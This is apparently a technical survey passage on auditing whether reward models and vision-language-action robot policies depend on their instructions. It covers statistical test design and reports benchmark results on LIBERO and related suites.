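An auditor can combine the strengths of these studies to test whether a released reward model follows the requirements in its prompts. This audit needs items in which one edit to the prompt changes which response is better.

**Prompts and responses.** Each item has two prompts that differ only in a requirement, such as the earlier questions about additive and subtractive primary colors. It also has two competent responses, each correct for one of the prompts. The auditor writes the responses without repeating the requirement, because otherwise a model could match the word "additive" in the prompt with the same word in the response. People check every item, and the auditor drops any they disagree on. The longer response should be the correct one for the longer prompt in only half of the items.

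The reward model scores both responses in an item under seven prompt conditions, giving 14 scores per item. The conditions are the two versions of the prompt, a paraphrase of each, the first version with a random web link, a prompt from an unrelated item, and no prompt.

**Statistic.** Let $y$ be the correct response for prompt $x$ and $y'$ the correct response for the edited prompt $x'$. The effect for one item is the change in win probability that the edit causes:

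$$E = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) - \sigma\big(r(x',y)-r(x',y')\big)$$

Prompt offsets cancel within each bracket. A model that ignores its prompt has $E = 0$ on every item, even if it can infer the questions from the responses. A model that is always right and very confident has $E$ close to 1.

**Tolerance and hypothesis.** In a pilot with 50 other items, paraphrases change the win probability by 5 percentage points on average. The auditor sets the tolerance at twice that, 0.10, and tests the null hypothesis that the average of $E$ is at most the tolerance. Both the effect and the tolerance are differences in probability, which avoids the mismatch in Reward Auditor.

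**Permutation scheme.** The auditor subtracts 0.10 from every $E$, calculates the t-statistic, and compares it with 9,999 values from random sign flips. Items from the same template share one random sign because they aren't independent. The test is exact only if the effects are symmetric around 0.10 when their true mean is 0.10, but with several hundred independent items it should be a good approximation. The auditor tests the paraphrases and the web link separately, using two-sided tests against zero with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

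**Sample size.** In the pilot, $E$ has a standard deviation of 0.35. If the true average is 0.15, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\times 0.35}{0.15-0.10}\right)^2 \approx 420$$

items, assuming that all of them are independent. The whole audit then takes 5,880 scores.

The unrelated prompts distinguish a model that ignores its prompt from one that responds only to the prompt's topic. The auditor groups the 420 items into 210 pairs and uses each item's first prompt as the unrelated prompt for its partner. The formula for $E$ is the same, with the partner's prompt as $x'$ and the partner's correct response as $y'$, and it needs no further scores.

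| Change | Model that ignores the prompt | Model that recognizes only the topic | Model that follows the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited requirement | No effect | Little effect | Large effect |
| Partner's prompt and response | No effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Paraphrase or web link | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |

With 420 items and a standard deviation of 0.35, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the average. An average of 0.22 would give an interval of 0.19 to 0.25, and the auditor could conclude that the model follows the requirements to a meaningful degree. An average of 0.11 would give an interval of 0.08 to 0.14, which includes the tolerance, so the result would be inconclusive.

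An average of 0.03 would give an interval of about 0.00 to 0.06, so the average effect in the right direction would be below the tolerance. But the model's output would still depend on the prompt, because with a standard deviation of 0.35, many individual effects must be large and cancel out. To conclude that the requirement has practically no effect on the output, the auditor would also have to show that the average absolute value of $E$ is below 0.10.

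## Experiments on policies that ignore instructions or observations

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy chooses a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". Developers usually start with a language model that can process images and add a component that outputs arm and gripper movements. They then train the network to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, a method called imitation learning. The instruction and the relevant parts of the image are both context, and a policy can ignore either.

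### Causal confusion

Ignored observations were a known problem in imitation learning before VLA policies existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes policies that rely on features that accompany an expert's actions but don't cause them. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes the typical symptom as low loss on recorded data but poor performance once the policy is in control.

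Suppose a 300-frame demonstration shows a car waiting at a red light, and the driver accelerates only in the last frame, when the light turns green. A policy that keeps the car still whenever its speed is zero matches the driver in 299 of the 300 frames, but on the road the car would never move again after stopping. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this the inertia problem. In the related copycat problem, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

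The car's speed nearly always matches the traffic light in such recordings, so de Haan and colleagues collected new evidence by acting in the environment. As *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarizes the method, it separates the observation into factors, trains a policy that can work under many different assumptions about which factors matter, and tries out those assumptions in the environment. De Haan and colleagues tested it only in simplified settings. Some researchers instead blame such failures on covariate shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

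### How much the data can reveal about instructions

Let $V$ be the camera image, $L$ the instruction and $A$ the action. The conditional mutual information between instruction and action given the image is the average amount by which the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction, for an observer who already has the image:

$$I(L;A\mid V) = H(L\mid V) - H(L\mid A,V)$$

Here $H(L\mid V) = -\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(L\mid V)]$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about the instruction once the image is known. The mutual information is zero exactly when instruction and action are conditionally independent given the image. The entropy of a sentence can't be negative, so dropping the last term gives an upper bound:

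$$I(L;A\mid V) \le H(L\mid V)$$

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) uses this bound to explain why VLA policies ignore instructions. People usually collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene. Suppose half the demonstrations show a cabinet with the instruction "open the cabinet", and half show a bottle with "pick up the bottle". The image then determines the instruction, so $H(L\mid V)$ is 0 and the bound is 0 bits. A policy that follows the instruction and one that uses only the image take the same actions and have the same loss, so no test on these recordings can distinguish the two policies. An ordinary independence test, which leaves out the image, would mislead the auditor because the instruction and action share one bit of information.

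Suppose every scene contains a bowl, a drawer and a stove, and the instruction is equally likely to be "put the bowl in the drawer" or "put the bowl on the stove". The policy's action can then carry at most 1 bit of information about the instruction. A policy that always obeys reaches this bound, because its action reveals the instruction. One that obeys 90% of the time reaches 0.53 bits. A policy that uses only the image stays at 0 bits and succeeds half the time. With $k$ equally likely instructions, the bound is $\log_2 k$ bits and the best success rate without the instruction is $1/k$.

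The bound is 1 bit only while the task can't be determined from the image. Once the arm has moved toward the drawer, the policy can infer the instruction from the image. If this happens after 20 of 100 frames, the bound averages 0.2 bits per frame. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related imbalance, in which a demonstration has hundreds of different images and actions but only one instruction. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit that found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training data were unique.

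A bound near zero limits what the demonstrations reveal, not what the network computes, so Lian and colleagues go too far in concluding that it prevents a policy from learning to use the instruction. If a policy that uses the instruction and one that ignores it both fit the data perfectly, the network's design and earlier training determine which one results.

### Policies without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained the same network with and without instructions on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks. In the Goal suite all ten tasks share one scene, while in the Spatial, Object and Long suites the scene identifies the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took three released policies trained with instructions and removed the instruction only at test time. The table shows success rates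 in percent.

| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' network | Yes | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
| Same network, trained without | No | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
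| π0 | Yes | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |

The Goal results fit the theory closely. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, a policy without the instruction can succeed at most 10% of the time, and none of the four does noticeably better. In the other suites, the network trained without instructions does nearly as well as the one trained with them. This comparison shows how much the data require the instruction, but not whether the full policy uses it. A reward model trained on responses alone has the same limitation.

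This varies widely among the released policies. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT loses almost nothing on Object, whereas π0 drops from 98.8% to 26.8%, even though the image is enough to identify the task. π0's actions therefore depend on the text, though perhaps only because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) ran 21,350 LIBERO episodes, mostly with OpenVLA-OFT, and similarly concluded that this policy follows a swapped instruction where the instruction is the only cue but ignores it where the layout predicts the task.

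Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 trials each. The policy succeeded 47.8% of the time with instructions and 44.7% without. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -1 to 7 points, so the instructions may have made no difference.

Their third experiment is harder to interpret. They trained on recordings of real robots and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training data. The network trained without instructions had an action loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the one trained with instructions. In the simulator, the network trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the other succeeded 55.2% of the time. Lian and colleagues consider the first network's failure the key evidence that policies learn a visual shortcut, but if the network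 trained with instructions had learned the same shortcut, it should have failed too.

### Rewarding dependence on the instruction

LangForce, Lian and colleagues' training method, adds a term that rewards actions from which the instruction is easier to predict than from the image alone:

$$\log p(L\mid A,V) - \log p(L\mid V)$$

The average of this quantity is the conditional mutual information. LangForce raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, and a change to the network's architecture accounted for only 2.3 of the 11.3 percentage points gained.

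Lian and colleagues also report that LangForce preserves uncertainty about the instruction. On LIBERO Goal, its average loss in predicting the instruction from the image was 9.47 nats per token, compared with 8.51 for the ordinary policy. These numbers can't be estimates of $H(L\mid V)$, which depends only on the data and is therefore the same for both policies. With ten equally likely instructions, $H(L\mid V)$ would be 2.3 nats for the entire sentence. LangForce's higher loss shows only that its network predicts the instruction less well.

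Depending more on the instruction may also make a policy worse at handling changes in the scene. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested several policies on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, LangForce succeeded 21% of the time on average and π0.5 succeeded 1%. When the instruction stayed the same but the objects swapped places, LangForce succeeded 7% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 21%. One possible reason is that LangForce relies so heavily on the text that it makes too little use of the image. The two policies also differ in architecture and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

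### Changing the instruction in a fixed scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reworded the instructions without changing the task. Success fell by an average of 25 points across ten policies. The smallest drop was 14.0 points, for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together, and the largest was 49.7, for the older OpenVLA.

If a policy ignored its instruction, changing the instruction would not lower its performance. A small drop is therefore ambiguous, as it is after irrelevant changes to a reward model's prompt. The large drop for OpenVLA shows that its actions depend on the text.

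Scores on this part of the benchmark have since risen. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for one recent policy, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2%. For the same reason as before, these scores don't show that the policies follow instructions.

Fei and colleagues then changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that replacing the instruction with "xxx" or a random string left the robot's path nearly unchanged. The robot also ignored its observations. After they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, it still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air.

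A robot that fails to fetch the tomato sauce may be ignoring the instruction, or it may lack the skill. Fang and colleagues separate the two by recording which task the robot completes. They gave the policies new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes:

| Policy | Completed the instructed task | Completed the original training task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
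| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of skill can't explain the last column, because the robots performed the wrong actions competently. In one suite, removing the original task's object raised the average success rate on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. The policies could carry out some of these instructions but acted on the familiar object when it was present.

The instruction still has some effect in the right direction. Fang and colleagues computed π0.5's action with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference. This raised the success rate from 13.2% to 16.8% without further training.

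Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on 59 new tasks in LIBERO scenes, with 20 episodes per task. It succeeded in 21.4% of episodes, compared with 93.8% on the original tasks. It succeeded in 29.3% of episodes when the instruction named a different object to pick up, and in none of the 260 episodes when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

The obvious remedy is to train on several instructions per scene, which raises the bound but doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to use the instruction, at least with the amount of training Hou and Zhao used. When they fine-tuned π0.5 on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. Adding the other 39 original tasks to the training data reduced it to 4%.

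Other experiments find policies that respond to the instruction but do not follow it correctly. *InstructMove* (2026) tested π0.5 in 100 fixed scenes and found that naming a new object could redirect the arm, but the robot often grasped something even when the instruction gave no valid target. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that changing the instruction altered the network's intermediate action predictions, while its attention could remain on the original object. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes policies that tie an instruction to one learned movement and repeat that movement in scenes that require a different one. In that case, the training data lacks different scenes that require different actions under the same instruction.

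### Comparing random policies

Many VLA policies, including π0 and π0.5, start from random noise and turn it into an action, so the same image and instruction can lead to different actions. If the robot reaches left under one instruction and right under another, the difference may be due to chance. The auditor therefore has to compare the distributions of actions under the two instructions, $p(a\mid v,\ell)$ and $p(a\mid v,\ell')$.

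One approach is to run the policy under both instructions with the same random noise, known as using matched seeds. Any difference in the first action, apart from rounding error, then comes from the instruction. But the distributions of actions may still be identical. For example, a policy might reach left when the noise is positive and right when it is negative under the first instruction, and do the reverse under the second. The actions would then differ in every matched pair, even though the robot would reach left half the time under both instructions.

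A two-sample permutation test directly compares the distributions of actions under two instructions. The auditor keeps the image fixed, draws 20 actions under each instruction with fresh noise, and shuffles the instruction labels. If the robot reaches left 14 times under one instruction and 6 times under the other, the p-value is about 0.026. For complete arm movements, the auditor can use a kernel statistic such as MMD instead of a difference in counts.

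Repeated draws of an action for one fixed image are independent, but successive actions within an episode are not, because each action affects the next image. Suppose an auditor records ten episodes of 100 steps under each of two instructions, and any two actions from the same episode have a correlation of 0.5. The 2,000 actions then carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. A test that shuffles individual actions at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 78% of the time.

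The auditor should instead reduce each episode to one result, such as the first object the robot touches, and shuffle the labels of whole episodes. Ten episodes under each instruction allow 184,756 arrangements, which is more than enough for the test. If the episodes are paired by starting state, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs.

Episodes of the same task aren't independent evidence about other tasks. If Hou and Zhao's 260 failures were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 1%. But they come from only 13 tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample, π0.5 could sometimes succeed on up to about 21% of similar tasks.

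### What to do and how to do it

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, used matched seeds and paired tests to study a different kind of instruction. "Put the carrot on the plate" tells the robot what to do, while "grasp the carrot by its green end" tells it how. They collected failed episodes from five policies on four simulated tasks and had a language model write a correction for each, such as moving the gripper further to the right before closing it. They then reran each episode from the same starting state in four ways:

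- with a new random seed and no correction
- with the correction and the original seed
- with a reversed correction (for example, left instead of right) and the original seed
- with a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the instruction, and the original seed

The table shows the percentage of failed episodes that succeeded when rerun.

| Policy | Failed episodes | Correction | Reversed correction | Neutral sentence | New seed |
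|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 17.3 | 11.3 | 31.6 | 36.1 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 35.7 | 26.1 |
| QwenGR00T | 142 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| LangForce | 84 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| All five | 684 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 19.7 | 20.9 |

The reruns with a new seed are an essential control because all these episodes had failed once, partly through bad luck, and some would succeed on a second attempt without help. Without the reruns, the 17.3% for π0 would look like a benefit of the corrections.

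Park and colleagues compared the conditions with McNemar's exact test, which uses only episodes whose outcomes differed between two conditions. π0's results imply that 18 episodes succeeded only with the correction and 10 only with the reversed one. If the two were equally helpful, a split at least this uneven among 28 episodes would occur 18.5% of the time. None of the five policies showed a significant difference between the correction and its reverse. With so few episodes with different outcomes, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

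Park and colleagues conclude that the corrections act as noise. The policies don't use the meaning of the added text to recover, but the text does affect the outcome. They recovered in about twice as many episodes with the neutral sentence as with the corrections. If the episodes were independent, McNemar's test on the totals would give a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference, no matter how many episodes succeeded under both.

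Success is an indirect measure of whether a policy follows a correction, so Park and colleagues also compared the robot's path under each correction with its path under the reversed one. They averaged the difference in position over each episode to get one result per episode and avoid treating time steps as independent. The path under the correction lay further in the requested direction in 53.5% of 581 episodes (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 57.4%), compared with about 50% expected by chance. The true interval may be somewhat wider because the policies shared the same tasks.

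The most direct evidence that the training data cause this problem is an experiment by Park and colleagues that changed only the instructions. In ordinary robot data, one sentence covers a whole episode, so the text never varies with how the robot moves. The researchers added a description of the movement to each segment of the demonstrations and retrained all five policies. The policies then moved in the requested direction in 84.4% of episodes, compared with 52.7% for policies given the same amount of training on the original instructions.

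Retraining didn't consistently raise success, and its effect didn't carry over to other kinds of instruction. Park and colleagues built three tasks in which only the text reveals how to act. In two of them, the instruction specifies which end of a carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on. When the retrained policies completed these tasks, they followed that detail 35% and 44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they ignored it. The added descriptions rarely included such details. In the third task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of the carrot, and the instruction says which side is open. In every successful episode, the gripper passed over the barrier.
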